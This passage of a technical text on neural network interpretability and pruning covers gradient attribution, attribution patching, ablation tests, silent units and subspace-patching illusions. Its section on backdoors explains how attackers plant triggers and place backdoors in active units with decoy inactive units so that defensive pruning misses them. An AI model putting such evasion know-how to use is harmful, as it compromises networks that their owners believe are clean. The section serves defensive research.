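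The baseline also has to be meaningful. If z₀ is 5, the average pre-activation of unit 3, its score is 0 at x = 0 and about −0.001 at x = 1. The two baselines disagree in the same way as zero and mean ablation. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* got better results with an average image than with the usual black one when explaining the decisions of robot controllers that use camera images. An average baseline removes the constant part of a signal, which helps show what is special about one image but hides a constant that the network depends on.

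*Conductance*, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2019, applies the idea to hidden units. It measures how much of the change in output passes through each unit as the network's input moves from a baseline to its actual value. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the example network's output rises by 1.522. Units 1 and 2 each account for 0.762 of this, unit 3 for −0.001 and unit 4 for 0. Unit 3's output is almost the same for any two inputs in the network's range, so conductance does not reflect how large that output is.

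### Components that attribution patching misses

The computation needed to test every unit has grown with model size. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B computes 2.7 billion separate neuron outputs on a 1,024-token prompt. Activation patching replaces one of these outputs with its value on a reference prompt and runs the model again, so an exhaustive test would need 2.7 billion runs per pair of prompts.

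*Attribution patching*, or AtP, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (value on the reference prompt − value on the original prompt) · gradient on the original prompt

With a reference value of 0, this is the same as Mozer and Smolensky's derivative estimate. Researchers can then test the highest-scoring components by real patching, which shows which effects AtP overestimated. Components that AtP wrongly scored near zero are harder to find because nobody tests them.

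Flat regions of the activation function are one cause of such misses. Suppose the earlier unit tanh(10x), where x is −1 or 1, has an outgoing weight of 1. Changing x from 1 to −1 lowers its contribution by 2, but a gradient estimate at its pre-activation predicts a fall of about 0.0000002. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues measured each neuron after its activation function, where the estimate in this example would be exactly 2. Replacing the value has the same effect at either place. Measuring after the activation function avoids the neuron's own flat region, but not those of the units it feeds.

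Attention has the same problem. When only one token's key changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve as its score changes. If the score falls from 5 to −5, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, but extrapolating from the slope at 5 gives a fall of only 0.066. On prompts asking the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model for a city's country, many of the components that AtP missed were keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Kramár and colleagues corrected this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later computation. The correction takes less compute than two additional forward passes, and it removed most of the misses for attention components.

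A second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop reduces this problem by blocking the gradient through each layer in turn and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two effects can't cancel in all of them. It needs one backward pass per layer. In one test, GradDrop corrected three large misses among the neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

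AtP* combines the two corrections but can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patched random subsets of components and compared the average effect of subsets that included a given component with that of subsets that didn't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component AtP* missed. The calculation assumes that component effects roughly add up, which is false for strongly redundant units.

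AtP* is also only as informative as the patching it approximates, which would miss unit 3 just as counterfactual ablation does.

### Scoring the neurons of a language model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients with RelP on individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with multiplication by a fixed number. For example, SiLU(v) = v·σ(v), so RelP calculates σ(v) on the current input and treats it as a constant. It also treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants. The forward pass stays the same, and a single backward pass gives all the scores.

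Applied to unit 3 in the same way, this approach would write tanh(z) as z times tanh(z)/z. At z = 5 the fixed multiplier is 0.2, while the true slope is 0.00018. This gives the correct score relative to zero, 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 2.0. But if z changes from 5 to 4, the same multiplier predicts that f will fall by 0.4, when it actually falls by about 0.001. A fixed multiplier can therefore account for a saturated unit's level but greatly exaggerate its variation.

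The main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". For each score, Arora and colleagues kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the rest to their means, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

faithfulness = (preference with the selected neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

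The reverse experiment fixed only the selected neurons at their means, which should destroy the preference. With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, both results were nearly perfect. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes.

This is good evidence that a gradient-based score can find the neurons whose variation a task needs. It doesn't show that the model could work without the other neurons, because the test holds each of them at its mean. A neuron like unit 3 would never be selected, but the selected neurons might fail without it.

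High scores also need checking by intervention. Arora and colleagues took 23 neurons that scored highly on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and grouped them into six clusters by apparent meaning. Scaling the neurons' outputs up or down changed the model's top answer for every cluster except the "state" cluster, despite its high scores. In another cluster, scaling a single neuron that responds to phrases about state capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

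### What predicts the effect of an ablation

Before gradient scores became common, many researchers judged units by how clearly they responded to one kind of input. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units matter more. They defined a unit's *class selectivity* as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A ReLU unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

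A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating it caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to cause less damage, mostly because of the early layers. Mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information about several classes, was no better a predictor.

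The choice of metric explains part of this result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that ablating one unit usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly, but found that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds greatly harmed recognition of bed-related classes. But according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a unit's selectivity only weakly predicts the largest accuracy drop for any class, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

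Ablating single units may also be the wrong test. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that redundancy can hide a unit's importance, and that ablating units cumulatively made selectivity look beneficial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop such units. Answering that requires training networks with a penalty on selectivity and comparing their performance.

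Weights have done somewhat better. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* reports that the sum of a unit's absolute weights is among the best signals of its importance in image classifiers. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that the change in a unit's incoming weights during training correlates with the accuracy lost by ablating the unit. In one of its networks, with 94.6% accuracy on MNIST, ablating one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while ablating another lowered it by 1.4. Four units had effects about this small, and they were the ones whose weights had not changed significantly.

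The study measured this change with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the distribution of a unit's weights before and after training. The test doesn't account for which weight belongs to which pixel, so a unit whose weights had swapped places would appear unchanged. The correlation held in almost all of the 20 further networks, but they all had the same small architecture. Weights that still look untrained are plausible evidence that a unit does little, but they don't show whether it is saturated or duplicates another unit.

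Liu and colleagues compared activity and gradients more directly by pruning units that scored as inactive on one measure or the other. They trained agents to make a simulated dog walk, using a network with normalisation and several parallel branches. Removing units with low GraMa scores hardly affected performance, while removing units with low dormant scores did more harm. They suggest three reasons why output size is a poor guide to a unit's importance in such networks: merging branches obscures each one's contribution, activation functions other than ReLU can output small values that matter, and normalisation changes the scale of the outputs.

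This pruning test used one task and four runs per method. It shows that low-gradient units were less important on average, but individual units such as unit 3 can still be exceptions. In a separate test with tanh units, resetting units by their GraMa scores worked better than by their dormant scores, but the share of inactive units still rose during training.

### Removing the constant part from a score

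A score can combine activity and weights without using gradients. In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, Jin and Li (2026) multiply a unit's average activity by the size of its weight to each unit in the next layer. Starting from the outputs, their method divides a fixed amount of credit at each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to these products. It removes units with too little credit and copies those with a lot. A unit that mainly feeds unimportant units gets little credit, however active it is. This addresses one of Mozer and Smolensky's objections to judging units by their outgoing weights.

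In tests on small image classifiers that learned a broad task and then a narrower one, this rule raised final accuracy by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points while using 24% to 60% as much computation as training without it. The gain disappeared when Jin and Li removed and copied the same number of units at random, so it depended on using the score to choose them. These results were for networks trained with Adam, and plain gradient descent gave less favourable ones.

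Average activity includes a unit's constant level, however. If we use the average absolute output for tanh units, unit 3 would get 70% of the credit in the example network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) corrects for this in a method that resets little-used units so that a network can keep learning. Its *mean-corrected contribution utility* is, for each outgoing connection,

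utility = |outgoing weight| · |h − average of h|

Subtracting the average gives a constant unit a score of zero, whatever its level and weight. The next layer's biases can absorb a unit's average, so the unit is needed only for its variation. The score resembles FLAP's but uses absolute values instead of squares.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) adapts an earlier form of this utility to tanh networks. It replaces the size of the unit's output with 1 − h², the slope of tanh, to favour units that can still change. When a unit feeds the network's output directly, as in the example network, this score equals the size of the gradient at the unit's pre-activation.

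The table gives the average of each score for the four example units. The last column is for tanh(10x) with an outgoing weight of 1, where x is −1 or 1.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | tanh(10x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of outgoing weight, or of gradient at output | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × size of output | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × distance of output from its mean | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.0003 | 0 | 1 |
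| Weight × slope, or size of gradient at pre-activation | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0.000000008 |

Unit 3 ranks first on scores that include its level and third on those that don't. The mean-corrected utility and the slope score agree about unit 3 but disagree completely about tanh(10x), which is saturated but carries one bit of information. Pruning by slope score would remove that unit. None of the scores shows that units 1 and 2 are copies of each other.

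### A procedure for the four example units

A sensible approach is to start with measurements that cover every unit at once, then use those that need more compute only on units whose role is still unclear.

The activation variances of units 1 to 4 are 0.24, 0.24, 0.00000003 and 0.67. Unit 3 is nearly constant on the sample, so we could probably fold its average into the next layer's bias. Unit 4 has a large variance, but this doesn't show that it matters, because the network may not use it.

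Multiplying each unit's variance by its squared outgoing weight gives 0.24, 0.24, 0.00000012 and 0 for units 1 to 4. Deleting unit 4 is safe on every input, including those outside the sample, because its only outgoing weight is exactly 0.

**The next step is to ablate each unit with zero and with its mean.** Only unit 3 gives very different average squared errors, 4.0 with zero ablation and 0.00000012 with mean ablation, which confirms that the network depends on the unit's level and not its variation. The mean-ablation errors equal the products from the previous step in this network, but they can be much larger or smaller than those products in a deeper one, depending on how later layers transform the change.

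Zero ablation and mean ablation are both worth running, since neither is always milder. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their means hurt performance significantly more than setting them to zero. The units were ReLUs, so many of them probably output 0 often and their mean value rarely.

**Ablating the remaining candidates together shows whether they can all be removed.** Units 1 and 2 each look removable when judged by accuracy, but the network fails when both are removed. Because they are copies, the right repair is to delete one and double the other's outgoing weight.

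Group effects of this kind also occur in trained networks. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removing two particular units together made the network misclassify more than half of the handwritten sixes. It had classified all of them correctly with either unit removed alone.

Folding unit 3 into the bias, deleting unit 4 and merging units 1 and 2 leaves

f(x) = 2·tanh(x) − 0.0003

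This network has one hidden unit, and for x between −1 and 1 its output differs from the original by at most about 0.001.

### What each pattern of results means

The table extends the procedure to other units. "Harmless" means that the change in the chosen metric stays below a tolerance fixed in advance.

| Output on the sample | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Further finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
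| always 0 | harmless | harmless | none needed | dead on the sample; deleting it changes nothing on these inputs |
| nearly constant, not 0 | harmful | harmless | none needed | acts as a bias; fold its mean into the next layer (unit 3) |
| nearly constant | either | harmful | small or rare changes have large effects | keep it, and look at the inputs on which it changes |
| varies | harmless | harmless | all outgoing weights are 0 | disconnected; delete it (unit 4) |
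| varies | harmless | harmless | removing it with other candidates is also harmless | not needed for this metric on this sample |
| varies | harmless | harmless | removing it with other candidates is harmful | other units can cover for it; keep enough of the group |
| varies | harmful | harmful | a linear combination of other units gives the same output | redundant; delete it and adjust the other units' weights |
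| varies | harmful | harmful | a different constant is harmless | the network needs a suitable level, not the variation; fold in that constant |
| varies | harmful | harmful | no constant or combination of other units can replace it | needed on the sample; keep it |

Units 1 and 2 fit two of these rows, depending on the metric. Removing either unit alone does not reduce accuracy, but removing both does. Removing either alone increases squared error, although the other unit can replace it exactly. Any classification of these units therefore has to be reported with the metric as well as the sample.

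None of the rows relies on a gradient. If a gradient is near zero but ablation does clear damage, saturation or cancellation has probably made the gradient misleading, and the ablation result should take precedence. Gradients are still useful in models with too many units to ablate individually, if researchers compute them at the units' outputs and test the results.

The right test depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the units that explain a behaviour can ablate those with the highest scores, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, and use random subsets to limit what this might miss. Someone shrinking the network plans to delete the units with the lowest scores, and these will include a needed unit if the gradient misses it. They should therefore ablate the low-scoring units as a group before deleting any, and if the damage is too great, divide the group and test the parts.

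## Units that are silent on the test sample but matter on other inputs

A unit that gives the same output on ten thousand inputs may still change on the next one. The argument for removing such a unit has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The unit's output is constant on the sample.
2. The sample represents the domain, which is all the inputs the network may meet.
3. Therefore the unit's output is constant on the domain, and folding it into the next layer's biases changes nothing.

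Recording a unit shows whether it is silent on the test sample, and algebra shows that a unit with constant output can be folded into the next layer's biases without changing the network's output. The argument for removing the unit also assumes that it stays silent on inputs outside the sample. When the argument fails, this assumption is usually the reason, and no measurement on the sample can confirm it.

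Units that look stable on one sample often stay stable on another. Only about 1% of the ReLU units that looked stable on Serra and colleagues' training images were unstable on the test images. But both sets came from the same collection, and a network in use may receive different kinds of input.

### Unit 3 outside its recorded range

Unit 3 of the example network, tanh(5 − x), is nearly constant for x between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer records it on that range, freezes it at its mean of 0.99984, and then uses the network on larger inputs.

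| x | Output of the full network | Output with unit 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 5 | −0.0002 | 2.00 |
| 6 | −1.52 | 2.00 |
| 7 | −1.93 | 2.00 |

At x = 7 the unit outputs −0.96, the full network outputs about −1.93, and the frozen version outputs about +2.0, so the label flips. Recording more inputs between −1 and 1, however many, would not have revealed this difference.

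Whether the flip does harm depends on the network's task. If the task is to say whether x is positive, the frozen network is right at x = 7 and the full network is wrong. But the full network's output is positive only for x between about 0 and 5, so its task might equally be to detect that range, in which case unit 3 sets the upper limit. The two tasks have the same answers for every x between −1 and 1, so we can't tell from a sample in that range which one the network learned.

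### How much silence shows

When the sample does come from the right domain, simple probability gives a limit on how often a silent unit can fire. Here a unit "fires" when its output leaves its resting value. If it fires on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent on n independent inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a unit is silent on n inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that its firing rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

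| Inputs without a firing | Upper limit on the firing rate | Firings this allows in a billion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 20,000,000 | 0.000015% | 150 |

A widely used language model soon processes a billion tokens, so a unit that never fires on 100,000 test tokens could still fire thousands of times in ordinary use.

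The limit also applies to only one unit at a time. Among 10,000 units that each fire at a rate of 3/n, about 500 would be silent on the sample by chance. The limit must rise to about 12/n to hold for all of 10,000 silent units together with 95% confidence.

Tokens are also not independent, which makes the true limit looser. Suppose 100,000 tokens come from 100 articles of 1,000 tokens each, and a unit fires only in legal contracts. If none of the articles is a contract, the unit is silent on all 100,000 tokens for the same reason. The sample is then closer to 100 independent inputs, and we can conclude only that the unit fires in at most about 3% of articles. In a billion tokens of similar articles, the unit could still fire in up to 30,000 articles, possibly many times in each.

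### The exception that looks least relevant

Most importance scores are averages over the sample, so a unit that fires only in a rare case can score low even when the sample includes that case. A unit that outputs 10 on one input in 100,000 and 0 on the rest has a variance of only 0.001, compared with 0.238 for unit 1 of the example network. Pruning by lowest variance would remove this unit first, although it contributes a lot when it fires.

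Mozer and Smolensky's network with one hidden unit for a rule and another for its exception shows the same effect. Over 100 training runs, the estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, with standard errors of 0.005 or less. The exception unit is therefore the first candidate for removal, although the network needs it when all four inputs are off.

The low score is correct as an average, since the exception is one case in sixteen. Anyone who considers that case as important as the other fifteen together has to weight it accordingly.

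A small random sample can also miss the all-off case. A sample of 16 inputs misses it 36% of the time, and it takes 47 inputs to bring that chance below 5%. If the case is missing, the exception unit is off on every sampled input and looks like a bias term.

Mozer and Smolensky also explain why the ranking reversed under squared error, which gave estimates of 0.033 for the exception unit and 0.029 for the rule unit. The network learns the exception last, so its remaining error when training stops is largest on that case, which outweighs the fifteen others under squared error. The reversal protects the exception unit in this network only because of when training stopped.

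### Images that pruned networks label differently

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for concentrated damage of this kind in image classifiers. They gradually removed the smallest weights during training, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between networks. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.68% to 72.60%.

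Average accuracy fell only slightly, but the change varied widely between classes. In 637 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the change differed significantly from the average. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so the 68 found at 30% pruning are weak evidence, but 637 is too many to explain by chance. The losses were also more concentrated than the gains.

They then compared the most common label that the 30 pruned networks gave each image with the most common label from the 30 unpruned ones. The two differed on 10.27% of the test images. Some of these images were probably close calls, where any small change could switch the label. Just storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, changed the most common label on about 4% of the images.

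Many of the affected images were already hard for an unpruned network, which labelled only 39.81% of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images, compared with 8.90% of the others. When the official label is wrong, it matters little if a network stops predicting it. The participants also judged that 43.55% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others.

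Tests on altered images avoid part of this problem, because the same alteration affects easy and hard images alike. At 90% pruning, accuracy on the ordinary test images fell by about 5% of its original value. It fell by 40.11% on images with shot noise, a kind of graininess, and by 7.73% on brightened images. Testing only on ordinary images would therefore have greatly understated the damage for a camera that produces grainy pictures.

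Pruning removed individual small weights from these networks, not silent units, so the results don't measure how often a silent unit matters on other inputs. They do show that average performance on a familiar test set is a poor guide to how much removing parts of a network harms it. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's spare capacity helps with unusual inputs.

### Calibration texts from several domains

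For language models, one remedy is to record unit activity on more varied texts before choosing which units to remove. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* used a mix of Wikipedia articles, web pages, code and mathematical texts for calibration, and compared this with calibration on a single source.

Calibrating on mixed texts instead of a single source had a small benefit. The unpruned Qwen2.5-14B model averaged 65.42% on six common-sense tests. With 25% of the model pruned, it averaged 53.96% after single-source calibration and 53.94% after mixed calibration. With 50% pruned, the averages were 35.90% and 37.35%, respectively. The paper describes the mixed texts as consistently better, but the result at 25% doesn't support that.

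The six tests contain no programming or advanced mathematics, so they could not show whether the code and mathematical texts had protected the units needed for those subjects. Although the averages at 25% are equal, some individual scores changed. With mixed calibration, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning rose from 71.16% to 74.97%, while the score on elementary science questions fell from 28.0% to 24.6%. The choice of texts may affect which abilities survive, but each figure comes from one pruned model, and chance could explain some of the difference.

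Mixing the texts also helps only if the score takes account of differences between them. The paper's formula for the combined variance is a weighted average of the variances within each domain:

V = α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + αₖVₖ

where αₖ is the weight given to domain k. Suppose a unit always outputs 0 in prose and always outputs 1 in code. Its variance within each domain is 0, so V is 0, and the formula marks it as a constant unit that can be folded away. The variance over all the texts together is 0.25 if the two domains have equal weight. A correct formula adds the spread of the domain means:

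total variance = V + Σ αₖ · (mean in domain k − overall mean)²

A program that simply computes the variance over the pooled texts includes this term automatically.

More text from the same source can't replace testing on different kinds of input. On Qwen2.5-7B with half the model pruned, the paper's method reached a perplexity of about 52 with 32 calibration samples and about 50 with 128 or more. Perplexity is an average over common text, so it stabilizes after few samples, and that stability is weak evidence about units that fire on rare inputs.

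### Units that carry a backdoor

An attacker can make an important unit silent on all clean test data by planting a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and have the wrong label. The trained network then works normally on inputs without the trigger. The rule of three doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker chooses a trigger that clean data don't contain.

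Some units that are silent on the test sample are ones the network's owner would want to remove, because they carry a backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observed that backdoors often relied on units that were mostly inactive on clean inputs, and proposed removing the least active units first. This could disable a backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But they showed that an attacker who expects such pruning can place the backdoor in units that are active on clean inputs, and add inactive units as decoys. Their final method therefore prunes the network and then trains it further on clean data.

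Later work looked at units' sensitivity instead of their low activity. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning* (Wu and Wang, 2021) found that a backdoored network often gave the attacker's label even without the trigger when the weights and biases of its units were changed in the most harmful way, and used this sensitivity to choose which units to remove. Low activity on clean data is therefore not a sign that a unit is harmless, and it doesn't reliably indicate that the unit carries a backdoor.

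### When an intervention activates a silent pathway

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network uses some part of itself because changing that part changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when researchers intervene on a direction instead of a single unit. They distinguish two properties:

- A direction is *causally disconnected* if setting the activity along it to any value leaves the output unchanged.
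- A direction is *dormant* if swapping in its values from other inputs in the distribution hardly ever changes the output much, but some other value would.

In the example network, with x between −1 and 1, unit 4 is disconnected and unit 3 is dormant.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers copy the activity along v from input A into the run on input B:

patched h = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)·v

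Now let v be an equal mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Suppose A and B differ by δ along the disconnected direction and not at all along the dormant one. The activity along v then differs by δ/√2, and the patch adds δ/2 along each direction. The change along the disconnected direction does nothing, but the change along the dormant direction can affect the output, even though A and B don't differ along that direction.

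For units 3 and 4, we copy their values from the run at x = 1 into the run at x = −1, where the network outputs −1.52.

| Part copied | Change in output |
|---|---|
| unit 4 | 0 |
| unit 3 | −0.0013 |
| units 3 and 4 together | −0.0013 |
| only the direction (unit 3 + unit 4)/√2 | +1.99 |

The last patch raises the output to +0.47 and flips the label. It does this by pushing unit 3's output to 1.99, a value that tanh can't produce. Units 1 and 2 signal whether x is positive, but someone who tried only this patch might conclude that units 3 and 4 do.

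### The evidence from GPT-2

Much of the hidden activity in a feed-forward layer can have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity don't affect what the layer adds.

Makelov and colleagues studied the task of completing prompts about Mary and John with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the running total just after that layer. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

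| Part patched | Feed-forward layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, all three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, but most of that effect depends on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and copying the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. After replacing the layer's weights with random ones, the researchers could still find a direction with a stronger effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original direction corresponds to something the model learned.

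They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A patch along one learned direction could change the location the model gave for the Eiffel Tower, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of that direction.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies along directions that have no effect on the next layer, so a correct description of what a network represents may well include a disconnected part.

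Their main example is a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues had already used. Its hidden outputs are (x, 0, x) and its outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1), so its output equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third produces the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that weights the first two units equally gives hidden outputs (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output as if the third unit had changed from 1 to 5.

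Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch has only 20% of its former effect, giving 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that carries the signal.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. A patch uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length restores the effect to 100%. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but rescaling removes it. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, and it too keeps 100% with rescaling. The reply is therefore right that the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, though for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this case, because rotating the hidden layer makes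 the two directions swap roles.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They treat the feed-forward patch as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. The original paper had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may work only for that pair. Neither objection explains why copying the whole feed-forward layer had the opposite effect to copying part of it.

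### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn that comparison into a general check. Copying the whole state at some place in the network involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from there. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example network, the direction (unit 3 + unit 4)/√2 contributes +1.989 and the perpendicular direction contributes −1.991, which leaves the two whole units with a combined effect of −0.0013.

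One study compared learned directions with whole states at 18,221 places in six small language models, where a place is one part of the text at one layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of the learned direction's effects at these 4,300 places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

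Much of the excess came from the training objective, because ordinary DAS training keeps rewarding a direction for having a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, the directions' effects ended up close to that target.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the check would pass it. In GPT-2 small, the direction in the running total that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore leave open whether the excess effects are illusions or signs of real but unused structure.

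They also leave open whether any input, and not only an edit, can activate these pathways. That is the important question for someone deciding whether to delete a unit. In the three-unit network, the dormant unit has an incoming weight of 0, so no input can activate it and deleting it is safe. Unit 3 of the example network is dormant only while x stays between −1 and 1, and an input of 7 changes it without any intervention.

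### Tests that go beyond the sample

The simplest test is to record the unit's activation on a wider variety of inputs. For a language model, these might include other languages, code, tables, very short texts and deliberately corrupted text. Reporting each kind separately helps, because a unit can be constant within every kind and still differ between them. In Rnj-1, the language model with many dead neurons in its early layers, more than 99% of those neurons were dead on all four datasets. This is better evidence that they stay silent on other inputs than silence on one dataset four times the size would be.

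Researchers can also search for an input that activates the unit. They start from an ordinary input and repeatedly change it in the direction that moves the unit's pre-activation most. The search should follow the pre-activation rather than the output, because the output hardly changes in a flat region. For unit 3, starting at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, following the output moves x by about 0.00002 on the first step, whereas following the pre-activation moves x by 0.1 on each step and reaches the steep part of the curve at x = 5 after 50 steps.

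A successful search proves that some input changes the unit's output, but the network may never receive that input in practice, for example if it is an image of meaningless noise. If the search fails, that is only weak evidence that no such input exists, since the search may have started in the wrong place. Searching is harder with text because words can't change by small amounts.

Forcing the unit on tests whether the rest of the network would respond to it. At x = 0.5 the example network outputs 0.92. Setting unit 3 to −1, the other end of its range, changes the network's output to −3.08, while setting unit 4 to any value changes nothing. The forced value should be one that the unit could produce, because a value outside its range, such as 1.99 for unit 3, may give a misleading result.

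Unit 3 responds to both tests, so it can be removed only if inputs near 5 and above lie outside the domain. If no search can activate a unit but forcing it has a large effect, the unit may implement a rare feature or a backdoor and is worth examining before deletion. If forcing has no effect on any recorded input, the unit is probably safe to remove, although a later unit may block the effect on those inputs but not on others. Outgoing weights of exactly 0, like unit 4's, rule this out.

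Only a proof can show that folding a unit is safe for every input in a domain. Unit 3 has a short proof when x is between −1 and 1, because its pre-activation is then at least 4, which keeps the unit on the flat part of its curve. If x can reach 7, the pre-activation can fall to −2, so the proof fails and folding is unsafe.

For larger networks, solver-based proofs that a ReLU unit is always off need an exact description of the input domain, such as a range of values for every pixel. The only comparable description that covers the texts people will send to a language model is the set of all possible texts, and far fewer units are constant on that whole set than on a test sample.
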